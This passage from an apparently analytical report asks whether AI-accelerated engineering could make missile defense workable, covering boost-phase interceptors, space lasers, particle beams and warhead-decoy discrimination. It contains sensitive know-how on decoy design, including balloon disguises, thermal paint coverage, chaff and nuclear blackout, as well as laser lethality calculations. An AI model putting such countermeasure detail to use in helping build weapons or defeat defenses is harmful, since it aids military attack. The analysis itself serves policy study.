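The defender's gains all come from making better use of the boost phase, which the attacker can shorten in response. Richard Garwin, a physicist who criticized Brilliant Pebbles, estimated in 1990 that a solid-fuel missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were about 5 percent heavier. A report to an early Strategic Defense Initiative panel is said to have put the lower limit at around 60 seconds, for a missile that carried up to 20 percent less payload. Wright cites Pentagon studies that found burn times of under a minute possible.

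A space-based interceptor has almost no chance against a missile that burns for 60 seconds. If it fired 45 seconds into the burn, with no time spent on a decision, it would have to reach the missile by 55 seconds. Accelerating at 15 g, it would travel about 7 km in those ten seconds. Even if it fired at the moment of detection, it would have only 25 seconds, enough to travel 46 km, but its satellite would be 300 km up. Faster decisions cannot solve this, because most of the boost phase is over before anyone can be sure of seeing the missile.

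A missile that burns for 100 seconds is less extreme, but it would still require a much larger constellation. Stein and colleagues estimate that stopping four such missiles from one North Korean base would take more than 5,000 interceptors in orbit, if each can reach 4 km/s and is fired 30 seconds after the missiles launch. Their model assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly. At 10 g, this would take about 41 seconds, so an interceptor with 70 seconds of flight would travel about 200 km instead of 280 km. The number of interceptors required would then double to more than 10,000.

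A rival would need time to make this change, because it would have to design, test and build new missiles. Those in service now mostly burn for about three minutes or longer. Russia has reportedly begun the change with its Topol-M, which burns much faster than the missile it replaced. If AI let the United States build a constellation in a few years, the system might face mostly older missiles at first. But a constellation sized for 180-second missiles would lose much of its value as the new ones arrived, and a software update could not restore it.

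### Salvos

An attacker needs no new technology to launch several missiles together, and the number of interceptors needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of missiles, according to the American Physical Society's figures for ten missiles. Cheap unarmed rockets would increase the number of interceptors further, because from orbit they would look like real missiles until after the defender had to fire.

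However, the attacker has to launch quickly, because the satellites' motion brings fresh interceptors overhead in about 200 seconds, and missiles launched farther apart than this count as separate attacks. At Pimpale's rate of one missile a minute, a submarine would fire three or four before the interceptors above it had been replaced. By the society's figures for the Hwasong-18, a constellation of 6,400 could therefore engage every missile on board, or one of 14,400 if the defender takes the full decision time. Pimpale allows 100,000 for a submarine with ten missiles. His estimate may be too high, provided that submarines launch no faster than he supposes, their missiles burn for about as long as a Hwasong-18, and the interceptors do not miss.

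Boost-phase defense looks most promising under the residual-strike standard for the same reason. If the surviving launchers fired in ones and twos, interceptors in different parts of the sky could deal with each separately. A silo field that launched all its missiles on warning of a first strike would be much harder to stop.

### Attacks on the satellites

A rival could also shoot the interceptors down before launching its missiles. *ASATs vs. Brilliant Pebbles* (Speed, 1990), a Livermore study, estimated that small ground-launched anti-satellite weapons (ASATs) had a 40 to 1 cost advantage over Brilliant Pebbles. The advantage arises partly because a satellite needs enough speed to stay in orbit, while a rocket sent to hit it only has to reach the same altitude for a moment. Speed estimated that this made the attacker's launch about seven times cheaper for an equal payload. The attacker's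 payload could also be lighter than the satellite.

The rest of the advantage comes from the absentee ratio. An attacker needs to destroy only the few satellites that will be within reach of its missiles when they launch. Speed expected only 1 or 2 percent of Brilliant Pebbles to be in a position to hit Soviet missiles during boost. If the United States needs 1,600 satellites to be sure of having one in the right place, North Korea might open a path for its missile by destroying one or two.

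The satellites could try to defend themselves. Speed considered letting them dodge, surrounding them with decoys and giving them small rockets of their own, and found that none of these was clearly cost-effective. Wright thinks a heavy satellite is unlikely to outmaneuver a small homing rocket, and that an attacker could also jam the communications the interceptors depend on. AI might help somewhat, for example by choosing when to dodge or by reassigning interceptors to cover a gap. But dodging takes propellant, and under the rocket equation a satellite's launch mass rises steeply with the amount of maneuvering it must do.

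Pimpale's reply, that a country recovering from a first strike would have few anti-satellite weapons left, applies only once war has begun. Speed also considered a slower contest in peacetime, in which the Soviet Union would shoot down interceptors and the United States would keep replacing them. The attacker's cost advantage fell to about 4 to 1, because the attacker could no longer target only the satellites overhead at a chosen moment. But the Soviet Union would have all its weapons and could start before the constellation was complete. Speed suggested that the most logical Soviet strategy might be to destroy each interceptor as soon as it reached orbit. Such attacks would risk war, but a government might take that risk if it believed the finished shield would leave it unable to retaliate.

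## Lasers and particle beams

Orbital interceptors have to be heavy and numerous because they have so little time to reach a missile while its engines are burning. Light travels 1,000 km in about a three-hundredth of a second. A missile moving at 5 km/s covers only 17 meters in that time, so a laser would have to aim only slightly ahead of it. A laser can also fire again, whereas each interceptor works once. But the laser has to put enough energy on one small patch of the missile's skin to burn through it, which takes more power, tighter focus and more accurate pointing as the distance grows.

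### How long the beam must stay on the missile

A laser beam widens as it travels, even with a perfect mirror, because light spreads out from any opening. This effect is called diffraction, and it sets the smallest possible width of the bright central spot:

spot width = 2.4 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror diameter

Take a 10-megawatt laser with a wavelength of one micrometer (a millionth of a meter) and a 4-meter mirror, firing at a missile 1,000 km away:

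2.4 × 0.000001 m × 1,000,000 m ÷ 4 m = 0.6 m

That spot has an area of about 2,830 square centimeters. It receives 84 percent of the beam's power, and the rest falls in faint rings around it:

8,400 kilowatts ÷ 2,830 cm² = about 2.97 kilowatts per cm²

If the missile's skin fails after absorbing 10 kilojoules per square centimeter, the laser needs about 3.4 seconds per missile. In the 100 seconds that Wright allows for an interceptor's flight, one laser could destroy almost 30 missiles within its range, ignoring the time it takes to switch targets. This would largely solve the salvo problem, because each extra missile would require a few more seconds of firing instead of hundreds or thousands of new interceptors. The absentee ratio would still be roughly 200, less than a third of the ratio for Wright's interceptors.

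Focus matters more than power. Doubling the power halves the time needed, while doubling the mirror's diameter cuts it to a quarter.

### How much heat a missile can take

The figure of 10 kilojoules comes from *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter 1984), which the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, wrote for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Carter thought a solid-fuel missile could probably absorb that much if its designers took modest care to remove weak points. The large liquid-fuel missiles of the time might fail at 1 kilojoule or less. He trusted his estimates to within a factor of two or three for future missiles, but only to within a factor of ten for existing Soviet ones.

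An attacker could raise the figure. Carter estimated that a layer of heat-shielding material would double or triple it, and that spinning the missile would triple it again, because any one spot would face the beam only a third of the time. He used 60 kilojoules for a missile with both protections. The table gives the number of seconds needed at 1,000 km, with the same wavelength and mirror as before:

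| Laser power | Liquid fuel, 1 kJ/cm² | Solid fuel, 10 kJ/cm² | Shielded and spinning, 60 kJ/cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kilowatts | 11 | 112 | 673 |
| 1 megawatt | 3.4 | 34 | 202 |
| 10 megawatts | 0.3 | 3.4 | 20 |

The power in the top row is close to that of the best military lasers today. A laser that strong would need most of the boost phase to deliver 10 kilojoules to one solid-fuel missile, and even that might not destroy it. Carter doubted that heating a missile at 30 watts per square centimeter would do any damage, however long it lasted, and this laser would deliver only about 90 watts per square centimeter.

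### Carter's constellation

Carter worked out what it would take to stop 1,400 Soviet missiles launched at once. He assumed 20-megawatt lasers powered by the reaction of hydrogen with fluorine, with 10-meter mirrors and a range of 4,000 km. The United States would need about 160 of them in orbit if the missiles burned for three minutes. The number was very sensitive to what the Soviet Union did:

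| Change | Laser satellites needed |
|---|---|
| None | 160 |
| Twice as many missiles | 320 |
| All missiles based in one region | 500 |
| Missiles hardened to 60 kJ/cm² | 960 |
| Fast-burning missiles | 800 to 1,600 |
| Lasers 100 times brighter | 20 to 30 |

Fuel was another obstacle. Carter estimated that the chemicals and satellites needed for every 1,000 missiles would fill about 1,000 space shuttle flights, or 15 million kilograms. He called this an impractical competition for the United States. Launching that much would now cost $24 billion at the Falcon 9's $1,600 per kilogram, or $1.5 billion at the $100 that Pimpale hopes for. Cheaper rockets have therefore weakened one of Carter's main objections without help from AI, although nobody has built the laser.

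### The gaps in 1987

The American Physical Society set up its own study because scientists disagreed so sharply after Reagan's 1983 speech. Its members came from universities, companies, the weapons laboratories and the military. They compared the performance of each kind of beam with what a national defense would require, and also examined mirrors, tracking, power supplies and the satellites' chances of surviving an attack. They did not estimate costs. Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, in *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, published the results with their colleagues in 1987:

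| Technology | Achieved by 1987 | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride laser | Over 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times |
| Iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times |
| Excimer laser (pulsed, ultraviolet) | 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 10,000 times |
| Mirror adjustment for ground-based lasers | Under 100 moving elements | At least 100 times |

The group found too little information to decide whether beam weapons could work, and thought that even an informed decision would take a decade or more of intensive research. Gregory Canavan, then at Los Alamos, was more optimistic and challenged the study on ten technical points. The study's cochairmen answered each point in Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel's *Debate on APS directed energy weapons study*.

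Some of these gaps have since narrowed greatly. Modern solid-state lasers, which generate light in glass fibers or crystals, typically have a wavelength of about one micrometer, compared with 2.8 for hydrogen fluoride lasers. With the same mirror, the shorter wavelength can be focused onto a spot with about one-eighth the area. A 300-kilowatt solid-state laser can therefore heat a target about as intensely as a 2.4-megawatt hydrogen fluoride laser, if their beams are equally good. The study's minimum for hydrogen fluoride was about 20 megawatts, so the gap has shrunk from a factor of 100 to a factor of eight or nine.

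### The Airborne Laser and its successors

The iodine laser improved even faster. The Pentagon put a megawatt-class version in the nose of a Boeing 747 and called it the Airborne Laser. Off the coast of California in February 2010, it destroyed a short-range, liquid-fuel ballistic missile during its boost phase. The test showed that a laser could track a rising missile and burn through it.

The Pentagon canceled the program in 2011, largely because the aircraft would have had to fly too close to an enemy's launch sites. According to the American Physical Society, the laser was planned to produce 3 megawatts, enough to disable a liquid-fuel ICBM at up to 600 km and a solid-fuel one at up to 300 km. The aircraft might have been able to hit North Korean missiles from outside the country's airspace, but not missiles launched from silos deep inside Russia or China.

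Since then, the military has turned to solid-state lasers for easier targets, especially drones. The most powerful weapon in a June 2026 demonstration for Defense Secretary Hegseth was Lockheed Martin's 300-kilowatt Valkyrie, according to Laser Wars' *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth*. Lockheed Martin (2023) announced a contract to reach 500 kilowatts, and Lockheed Martin (2025) announced another for a 500-kilowatt weapon. These contracts do not prove that a laser works at that power. The Pentagon is also funding research on megawatt-class lasers for use against ballistic missiles. A one-megawatt laser would still need 34 seconds to destroy the solid-fuel missile in the example.

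Keller (2026) reports in *The US military wants to showcase battle-ready laser weapons by 2028* that a directed energy demonstration linked to Golden Dome is due in the summer of 2028. Progress toward weapons that troops can use has been uneven. Keller reported in March that the Army has decided not to turn its 300-kilowatt laser into a regular program. The Air Force plans a new airborne laser effort for fiscal 2027. Many of the Navy's newest destroyers lack the spare electricity for a 60-kilowatt laser.

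In 2025 the American Physical Society reported widespread agreement that no laser on an aircraft, drone or satellite would be able to disable ICBMs within 15 years. That is probably right if research continues at its usual pace. But the society's source is from 2020, before AI could do much engineering, so it is weak evidence about what AI-driven research could achieve.

### What faster research could improve

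Pimpale is more confident in solid-state lasers than in any other beam weapon, because engineers can do most of the testing on the ground. These lasers produce light in a solid, so weightlessness and vacuum are less likely to change how they behave. An AI system could propose a design and get test results fairly quickly, which is much harder with an interceptor that has to be tested in flight.

Heat is the main limit on these lasers. A 10-megawatt laser would need to deliver 34 megajoules of light to destroy a solid-fuel missile. If it turned 40 percent of its electricity into light, it would use 85 megajoules of electricity, or about 24 kilowatt-hours, which is less than an electric car's battery can hold. The hard part is supplying that energy in 3.4 seconds while removing 51 megajoules of waste heat before the laser damages itself. The satellite could store all of this heat by melting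 about 150 kg of ice, then radiate it away later. Getting the heat out of the laser quickly enough is a problem of materials and design, where AI might well help. Greater efficiency would reduce both the electricity needed and the waste heat.

Combining beams is another way to get more from existing lasers. If the crests and troughs of several beams line up at the target, the peak brightness rises with the square of the number of beams. In theory, six 300-kilowatt lasers, each with its own 4-meter mirror, could match the peak brightness of a single laser of nearly 11 megawatts:

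6² × 0.3 = 10.8 megawatts

The spot would be smaller, so the beam would have to be pointed more accurately. The satellite would also have to keep its mirrors aligned to within a fraction of a micrometer while pumps, motors and heat disturbed them. By 1987, researchers had done this kind of alignment only at low power. Faster control software should help, but it can correct an error only if the sensors measure it and the mirrors can physically compensate for it.

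Adaptive optics might allow the laser to stay on the ground and bounce its light off mirrors in orbit. A sensor measures how the air distorts light from a beacon in space, and the laser's mirror changes shape to cancel that distortion. The correction has to be finished within a few milliseconds, before the air changes. Bloembergen and colleagues expected this to need more than 10,000 adjustable elements and a great deal of computing. The computing is surely easier now, but a strong beam also heats the air it passes through, and they warned that the resulting distortion might be impossible to correct. Clouds can also block the beam. Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that it would take five widely separated sites for at least one to be clear 99.7 percent of the time. Pimpale points out that a country planning a first strike could wait for good weather.

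None of this eliminates diffraction, though a larger mirror reduces its effect. The laser must also hold its 0.6-meter spot on the missile's dim body rather than its plume. This requires keeping the beam steady to well under a millionth of a radian, which spans one meter at 1,000 km.

### How an attacker could respond

An attacker could add heat shielding without advanced AI. Carter describes a version that adds 10 kg per square meter of the missile's surface. Combined with spinning the missile, this could raise the time the 10-megawatt laser needs from 3.4 seconds to 20. The defender could get back to 3.4 seconds with a mirror about 10 meters wide, because the time falls with the square of the diameter. However, the 1987 study put the practical limit for a single mirror that turns quickly at about 8 meters, so the defender would probably have to combine several smaller ones.

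Faster-burning missiles would hurt a laser defense less than they would hurt interceptors. Carter thought they would leave his lasers 20 to 40 seconds to fire. In that time, the 10-megawatt laser could still destroy about 6 to 12 missiles within its range, or one or two if the missiles were also shielded and spinning.

The attacker could also target the satellites, as it could target orbital interceptors. Bloembergen and colleagues noted that a laser too weak to destroy missiles might still damage a satellite's sensors and mirrors, which are more delicate than a missile's skin. A rival might therefore be able to blind the defense with a laser years less advanced than the defender's.

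### Neutral particle beams

A particle beam penetrates several centimeters into its target and damages the inside, so a thin heat shield does not stop it. An accelerator speeds up hydrogen atoms that each carry an extra electron, then strips off that electron to leave a neutral beam, which the Earth's magnetic field cannot bend. Carter estimated that melting aluminum takes about 1,000 joules per gram, destroying electronics takes 10, and disrupting them takes as little as 0.01.

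The air is a much bigger problem for particles than for light. Even a very thin atmosphere strips the particles' remaining electrons, and Earth's magnetic field then bends the particles off course. In Carter's example, the beam could not reach a missile below 160 km, so a missile whose motors burned out at 200 km would be exposed for only about ten seconds. Bloembergen and colleagues calculated that structural damage would take roughly that long, even with an accelerator far beyond any that existed. A missile that burned out at 80 or 90 km would never be exposed during its boost phase. Disrupting a missile's electronics would be quicker than damaging its structure, but the defender might not be able to tell whether it had worked.

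The United States tested a particle accelerator on a suborbital rocket in an experiment called BEAR. Pimpale writes that the Pentagon dropped its last work on neutral particle beams in 2019 because it did not expect a usable weapon soon.

A particle beam might be more useful for telling warheads from decoys than for destroying missiles. A heavy object struck by the particles gives off more detectable radiation than a balloon decoy does. Bloembergen and colleagues thought that testing an object this way could take between a tenth and a thousandth of the time needed to destroy it, though the accelerator would have to be about as powerful as one meant to destroy the object.

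## Telling warheads from decoys

A particle beam could show which objects are heavy, but no country has one in orbit. A midcourse defense therefore has to find the warhead with radar and infrared sensors, which measure an object's surface and motion but not what is inside it. Machine learning is good at recognizing objects in sensor data, so it could help, but how much depends on how different a warhead and a good decoy look to those sensors.

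### Why light and heavy objects stay together

Gravity pulls harder on a heavy object, but a heavy object is also harder to accelerate, and the two effects cancel exactly. If G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Earth, m the mass of the object and r its distance from the Earth's center, then:

acceleration = force ÷ mass = (GMm ÷ r²) ÷ m = GM ÷ r²

Above the atmosphere, an object's trajectory does not depend on its mass, so a half-kilogram balloon and a one-tonne warhead that leave the missile at the same velocity will travel together for 20 minutes or more.

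Air slows a light decoy more than a warhead that looks identical, because drag depends on size and shape, not weight. If an empty balloon weighs 0.5 kg and a matching one contains a 1,000 kg warhead, the air slows the empty one about 2,000 times as strongly. A radar could measure the difference as they began to re-enter, but by then it is almost too late for an interceptor that works only in space. In 2000 the Pentagon's goal was a kill vehicle that could hit targets down to an altitude of 130 km. *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) points out that the interceptors would have to be well on their way before the balloons slowed, and then switch to the right target in flight. The attacker could also include a few heavier decoys, which fall farther before they slow noticeably.

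### What the sensors can measure

A radar measures an object's distance from the time an echo takes to return, and its speed toward or away from the radar from the change in the echo's frequency. The strength of the echo depends on the object's size, shape and material. To measure objects separately, the radar must also be able to tell their echoes apart, which depends on its bandwidth, the range of frequencies in each pulse:

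smallest separation = speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

A radar with a bandwidth of 5 megahertz can distinguish objects 30 meters apart along its line of sight, and one with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz can distinguish objects 15 centimeters apart. The large early-warning radars have only a few megahertz, so a warhead and several decoys may appear as one echo. X-band radars, which use a wavelength of about 3 cm, have far more bandwidth. They can measure an object's length and how it spins and wobbles, and they can build up a two-dimensional image of it as it turns. The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) considers long observation by these radars a prerequisite for telling warheads from decoys.

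An infrared sensor measures the heat an object gives off. Readings at two or more wavelengths reveal the object's temperature, and its brightness then indicates its surface area and how readily that surface radiates. A series of readings shows how fast the object warms or cools, which is a clue to its weight. The kill vehicle carries such a sensor but has little time to use it. According to the American Physical Society, objects first appear to it as points of light about a minute before impact, and it cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

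### Decoys and disguises

The simplest decoy is a replica, a light copy of the warhead. It has to match the warhead's shape, radar echo and wobble, and may need a small heater to match its temperature. The United States built replicas for some of its Titan missiles in the 1960s. The 1987 study of beam weapons estimated that a replica might weigh as little as a few kilograms, including the hardware to release it.

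A replica fails if the defender finds one small, consistent difference between it and the warhead. The attacker can avoid this by making every object slightly different, so that the warhead is no longer the only one unlike the rest. Cone-shaped decoys could vary in length and in the roundness of the nose, with small weights inside to change how each one wobbles.

The attacker can also disguise the warhead, a method called anti-simulation. The Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT brought together Sessler and ten other physicists and engineers, who worked out in detail how a country with its first ICBMs might do this. It would put the warhead inside a balloon of aluminized plastic, which radar waves cannot pass through, and release many empty balloons with it. Strings would hold the warhead in place so that the balloon moved with it. Because the strings would dimple the balloon's surface,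 the empty balloons would contain them too.

Hiding the warhead's heat takes more care. In sunlight, a balloon's temperature depends almost entirely on its surface. A sphere covered in white titanium dioxide paint settles at −46 °C, and one of bare aluminum foil at 181 °C. The attacker could paint between 21 and 26 percent of each balloon's foil with white enamel, so that the balloons' temperatures spanned about 10 degrees, centered near room temperature. A warhead near room temperature would hardly affect its balloon. If it were wrapped in shiny foil and five degrees warmer than the balloon, it would radiate only a few watts to the balloon, while 10,000 watts of sunlight fell on the outside. At night the paint makes no difference, and empty round balloons cool to about −93 °C. The attacker would then need small heaters, or balloons of different shapes with insulation around the warhead.

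These balloons are light. Sessler and colleagues describe one three meters wide that weighs half a kilogram, or about a kilogram with the equipment to release it. A missile carrying a 1,000 kg warhead might spare 100 kg for countermeasures, enough for up to 100 balloons. NASA put slightly larger balloons into orbit in the 1960s to measure the density of the upper atmosphere, and details of how it made them have been public for decades.

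Chaff hides a warhead from radar in a cloud of thin wires, each half as long as the radar's wavelength. For an X-band radar that is 1.5 cm, and a pound of chaff can contain millions of wires. The attacker would first have to weaken the warhead's echo. Seen from the front, a sharp cone with a rounded back returns an echo about 10,000 times weaker than a flat-backed cone's, and comparable to a single wire's. Empty clouds would then serve as decoys. Chaff does not hide heat, so the attacker would also have to put a flare in every cloud or a heated balloon in each empty one.

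An attacker could also fool radar by mounting small transmitters on the warhead and decoys. These would respond to each radar pulse with a signal strong enough to drown out the natural echo. The attacker could also make decoys from the missile itself by breaking up its final stage into pieces whose echoes resemble a warhead's. The American Physical Society reports that North Korea has shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage.

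### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere creates a cloud of electrically charged gas that absorbs and bends radar waves. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km would produce a cloud more than 400 km across. Within 15 minutes, the cloud would extend from below 300 km to nearly 1,000 km in altitude, and radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it. Pentagon researchers found in 1963 that even much smaller clouds, 10 to 100 times less dense, caused low-frequency radars to misplace objects by an average of 4 km. The apparent strength of the echoes also varied by a factor of 10,000, so the readings would be of little use to any classifier.

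The cloud absorbs higher frequencies less, because absorption falls with the square of the frequency. An X-band radar operates at about 22 times the frequency of the early-warning radars, so the cloud absorbs its signal nearly 500 times less. An X-band radar might therefore track the objects for part of their flight, but their echoes would still fluctuate, making the objects harder to recognize. The explosion would also create a bright infrared background that could hide the warheads from the kill vehicle, though researchers have studied this effect less.

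An attacker that uses a warhead this way gives up a target, and one megaton is at least four times the estimated yield of North Korea's largest test. But the attacker could set its warheads to explode when an interceptor comes close. The attacker would then lose only a warhead that the defense was probably about to destroy, and the cloud would help protect the warheads behind it.

### How hard it is to build a good decoy

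The physics of these countermeasures is fairly uncontroversial, but experts disagree about whether a country could make them work. Uzi Rubin, the first director of Israel's missile defense organization, checked some of the calculations in *Countermeasures* and found them correct, but objected that the devices were harder to build than to imagine. A balloon folded around a warhead has to survive the launch, leave room for metal mountings, cables and hatches, and inflate without tearing.

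In *Response to Uzi Rubin's "Comments on the UCS Report on Countermeasures"*, Dietz, Fetter and colleagues (2000) answered with a more detailed design. The mounting posts would pass through holes in the balloon, with plastic flaps that sprang shut once the warhead separated. They argued that none of this was difficult for a country that could already build an ICBM and a nuclear warhead. They are probably right that it is easier than building the missile. But the design was still only on paper, and small faults in the built version could let the defense identify a decoy.

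In a later SpaceNews article, Rubin called countermeasures "neither simple nor cheap". His main example was Chevaline, a countermeasure system that Britain developed for its submarine missiles at a cost of billions of dollars. This example probably overstates how hard it is to fool today's American defense. Dietz and colleagues had already pointed out that British and American designers had to defeat the nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow. A single interceptor could destroy several balloons at once, and some interceptors worked inside the atmosphere, where balloons are useless.

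The two sides also disagree about testing. The National Research Council doubted that an attacker could trust its countermeasures without extensive tests, which the United States might observe and learn from. Dietz and colleagues thought an attacker could test balloons well enough on the ground, out of sight. In June 2024 North Korea said it had tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but South Korean video suggests that the test probably failed. That gives Rubin's argument some support for a defense against North Korea, but much less for one against Russia or China. US intelligence judged in 1999 that both countries had been developing countermeasures for decades and were probably willing to sell the technology.

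Two official reviews drew on secret information but reached different conclusions. JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010), the public summary of a classified study, concluded that an attacker with reasonable time, money and expertise could in principle field countermeasures that the defense could not handle at any reasonable additional cost. But it said that much remained to be learned about whether such countermeasures were practical.

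The National Research Council called the need for midcourse discrimination a "hard fact" that no practical missile defense could avoid. But it thought that with better radars, better use of the kill vehicle's sensors and time for a second shot, the United States could soon achieve an "adequate" level of discrimination and had a reasonable chance of staying ahead of countries like North Korea and Iran. Much of the supporting analysis is in a classified appendix, so outsiders cannot check it. The council did not think it practical to defend against a large attack by Russia or China.

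### Decoys in American tests

Flight tests have done little to show whether the United States can tell warheads from decoys. The first two intercept tests of the system that became Ground-based Midcourse Defense each used a mock warhead and a single balloon. When later tests included decoys, engineers made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the kill vehicle in advance to look for the difference, according to the American Physical Society. As of 2021, no test of the system had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures. A decade earlier, JASON found that the tests often did not challenge the system's ability to discriminate.

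The Pentagon's testing office says the system can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. The American Physical Society rejects the stronger claims that some prominent figures have made for American defenses. According to Arms Control Today's *Report Critiques U.S. Missile Defense*, Philip Coyle, a former head of the testing office, called telling warheads from decoys "the Holy Grail" in 2012 and said that no one really knew how to find it. Lamb and Grego wrote in July 2025 that the Pentagon had made little progress on the problem. In January 2026, Wright still considered it unsolved and noted that putting midcourse interceptors in orbit would not remove it.

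### What a better classifier could do

A classifier is a program that sorts objects into categories, in this case warheads and decoys. It can combine many sensor readings and find patterns that people would miss, but it cannot add information that the readings do not contain.

Suppose a missile releases one warhead and 20 decoys, and the sensors give each object a single score. Warhead and decoy scores each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with warheads scoring higher on average. The defense wants a 95 percent chance of firing at the warhead, so it fires at every object that scores above a cutoff that 95 percent of warheads would exceed. That cutoff is 1.645 standard deviations below the average warhead score.

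If warheads score one standard deviation higher than decoys on average, the cutoff is 0.645 standard deviations below the average decoy, and 74 percent of decoys exceed it:

(20 × 0.74) + 0.95 = about 16 objects

The same calculation for other separations gives:

| Average gap between warhead and decoy scores, in standard deviations | Objects the defense must fire at |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 |
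| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 |

A better program could not do much more with the same scores, because the scores of warheads and decoys overlap. AI can help if the present software wastes information, for example by ignoring how an object's temperature changes as it turns. It might then widen the gap between the average warhead and decoy scores from one standard deviation to two and halve the number of targets. The attacker tries to push the gap back toward zero, and might nearly succeed by putting the warhead in a well-made balloon.

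The present American system has 44 interceptors. If its operators fired four at every suspicious object, a gap of one standard deviation would require 63 interceptors for a single missile. With a gap of three standard deviations, the existing 44 would be enough for about four missiles.

A 95 percent chance of firing at each warhead is also too low to defend cities. Against ten missiles, the defense would fire at all ten warheads only about 60 percent of the time. To raise that to 95 percent, it would need a 99.5 percent chance for each warhead. Even with a gap of three standard deviations, it would then have to fire at about eight objects per missile instead of three.

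Pimpale's plan to put dozens of small kill vehicles on each interceptor would let the defense shoot at many more objects. If the 20 missiles in his example released 100 balloons each along with their 320 warheads, the defense would face 2,320 objects. Two hundred interceptors with 24 kill vehicles each would have 4,800 shots, or about two per object. At the 56 percent success rate of today's scripted tests, two shots would stop 81 percent of the warheads and let about 60 through. Even a mediocre classifier that ruled out half the objects while rarely discarding a warhead would let the defense take four shots at each of the rest, and about 12 warheads would get through. A kill vehicle might still pass through a large balloon without touching the warhead inside.

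### Training on the wrong decoys

Engineers have trained neural networks to tell warheads from decoys by how their radar echoes change as the objects spin and wobble. Most published work uses simulated echoes or echoes from models in a laboratory. High accuracy in these tests shows that a network can recognize the decoys its designers thought of, but a rival's decoys may be quite different.

Rivals have good reason to hide their decoys, so real examples are scarce. The Missile Defense Agency develops its own models of enemy missiles for its simulations. The American Physical Society reports that, as of 2018, the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated those models. A classifier trained on the simulations would learn any mistakes in them.

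AI could make more use of existing data. The National Research Council complained that 40 years of infrared and other optical measurements from flight tests were "lying fallow". When it asked the Missile Defense Agency for the data, the agency did not seem to know where to find them. Reanalyzing them would be cheap and might reveal how insulation, fuel debris and spent stages behave, but the defender would learn less about decoy balloons that a rival had never flown.

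A rival might also design objects to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel it, and they have since made physical objects that networks mislabel. Missile defense had a version of this problem long before. A defense facing hundreds of objects saves time by rejecting any that look nothing like a warhead. Sessler and colleagues pointed out that a disguised warhead could be among those rejected. The attacker could also include one decoy that looked exactly like an undisguised warhead, to draw the interceptors.

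To fool a classifier reliably, the attacker needs to know something about it. Dietz and colleagues argue that the long American test program would reveal a good deal about the sensors. The software would be easier to keep secret, and the defender could change it shortly before a war, so an attacker could not be sure that a trick that worked on its own copy would work on the real system. But disguises like the balloon remove the differences that any classifier would need, so they do not depend on knowing the software.

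### Better measurements

The alternative is to collect more information. Watching for longer helps because random errors tend to cancel. If each reading separates warheads from decoys by one standard deviation and the errors are independent, nine readings together separate them by three standard deviations (√9). The defense could then fire at three objects instead of 16. The National Research Council wanted X-band radars and the kill vehicle's sensor to watch the objects together for more than 100 seconds. It added that some countermeasures might stop working before a second interceptor arrived.

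But repeated readings cannot remove differences that the attacker has put there on purpose. Suppose a careless attacker leaves the warhead's balloon 10 degrees warmer than the average decoy. The sensor's error has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the attacker has varied the balloons' temperatures by the same amount. One reading gives a separation of:

10 ÷ √(10² + 10²) = about 0.7

More readings would reduce the sensor's error but not the variation among the balloons, so the separation could never exceed 10 ÷ 10, or 1. Even at that limit, the defense would have to fire at 16 of the 21 objects. To do better, it would have to measure something else, such as how the balloons move.

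Radars viewing the targets from several angles would defeat some tricks. A warhead shaped to return a weak echo does so only within about 60 degrees of its nose, so a radar off to the side might find it inside a cloud of chaff. Extra radars would help less with round balloons, which look much the same from every direction. Combining data from different sensors is also difficult. Radar measures distance precisely but direction poorly, while the kill vehicle's infrared sensor measures only direction. If the balloons are close together, the kill vehicle may not be able to match the objects it detects to the radar's map. Better software could help if the measurements are precise enough to allow only one match.

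The most useful new measurement would be mass, because a lightweight balloon cannot imitate a warhead's. Sunlight already pushes on a three-meter balloon with a force of about 0.00003 newtons, which is the power of the sunlight hitting it divided by the speed of light. Over 20 minutes, that would change the speed of an empty half-kilogram balloon by about 8 cm per second but have almost no effect on one with a warhead inside. An X-band radar might detect the difference. However, the attacker could give the warhead the same change in speed with a jet of about 100 grams of compressed nitrogen.

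An object's response to a deliberate push would be harder to imitate. The defender could push it with a pulsed laser that boils off a trace of its surface, or with a puff of gas from a kill vehicle flying ahead of the others. A push of half a newton-second, about the momentum of a gently thrown tennis ball, would change the empty balloon's speed by one meter per second and the one-tonne warhead's by half a millimeter per second. After 100 seconds, the balloon would be 100 meters off its original path and the warhead only 5 cm. To hide this difference, the attacker would have to tie the objects together or equip the warhead to detect the push and move itself in the right direction.

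A laser could also destroy the balloons. The 300-kilowatt laser considered earlier, with its 4-meter mirror, would be far too weak to destroy most missiles at 1,000 km, but the plastic film of the half-kilogram balloon is only about a hundredth of a millimeter thick. Even if the aluminum reflected 95 percent of the light, the beam would melt the film it hit in about a tenth of a second. Covering the side of the balloon facing the laser would take about 25 spots, or 2.5 seconds. One hundred balloons would take a little over four minutes, not counting aiming time. Midcourse flight lasts long enough for this, though it might take several satellites, since each would pass in and out of range. This supports Pimpale's idea of using lasers in orbit mainly to deal with decoys.

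An attacker who expected this could put a replica of the warhead inside each decoy balloon. If each replica and its balloon weighed 5 kg, the same 100 kg of payload would provide 20 decoys instead of 100. Once the laser had removed the balloons, the defender would have to tell a bare warhead from 20 light copies. X-band radar, long observation and a good classifier are much better suited to that task.

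## The cost of stopping one more missile

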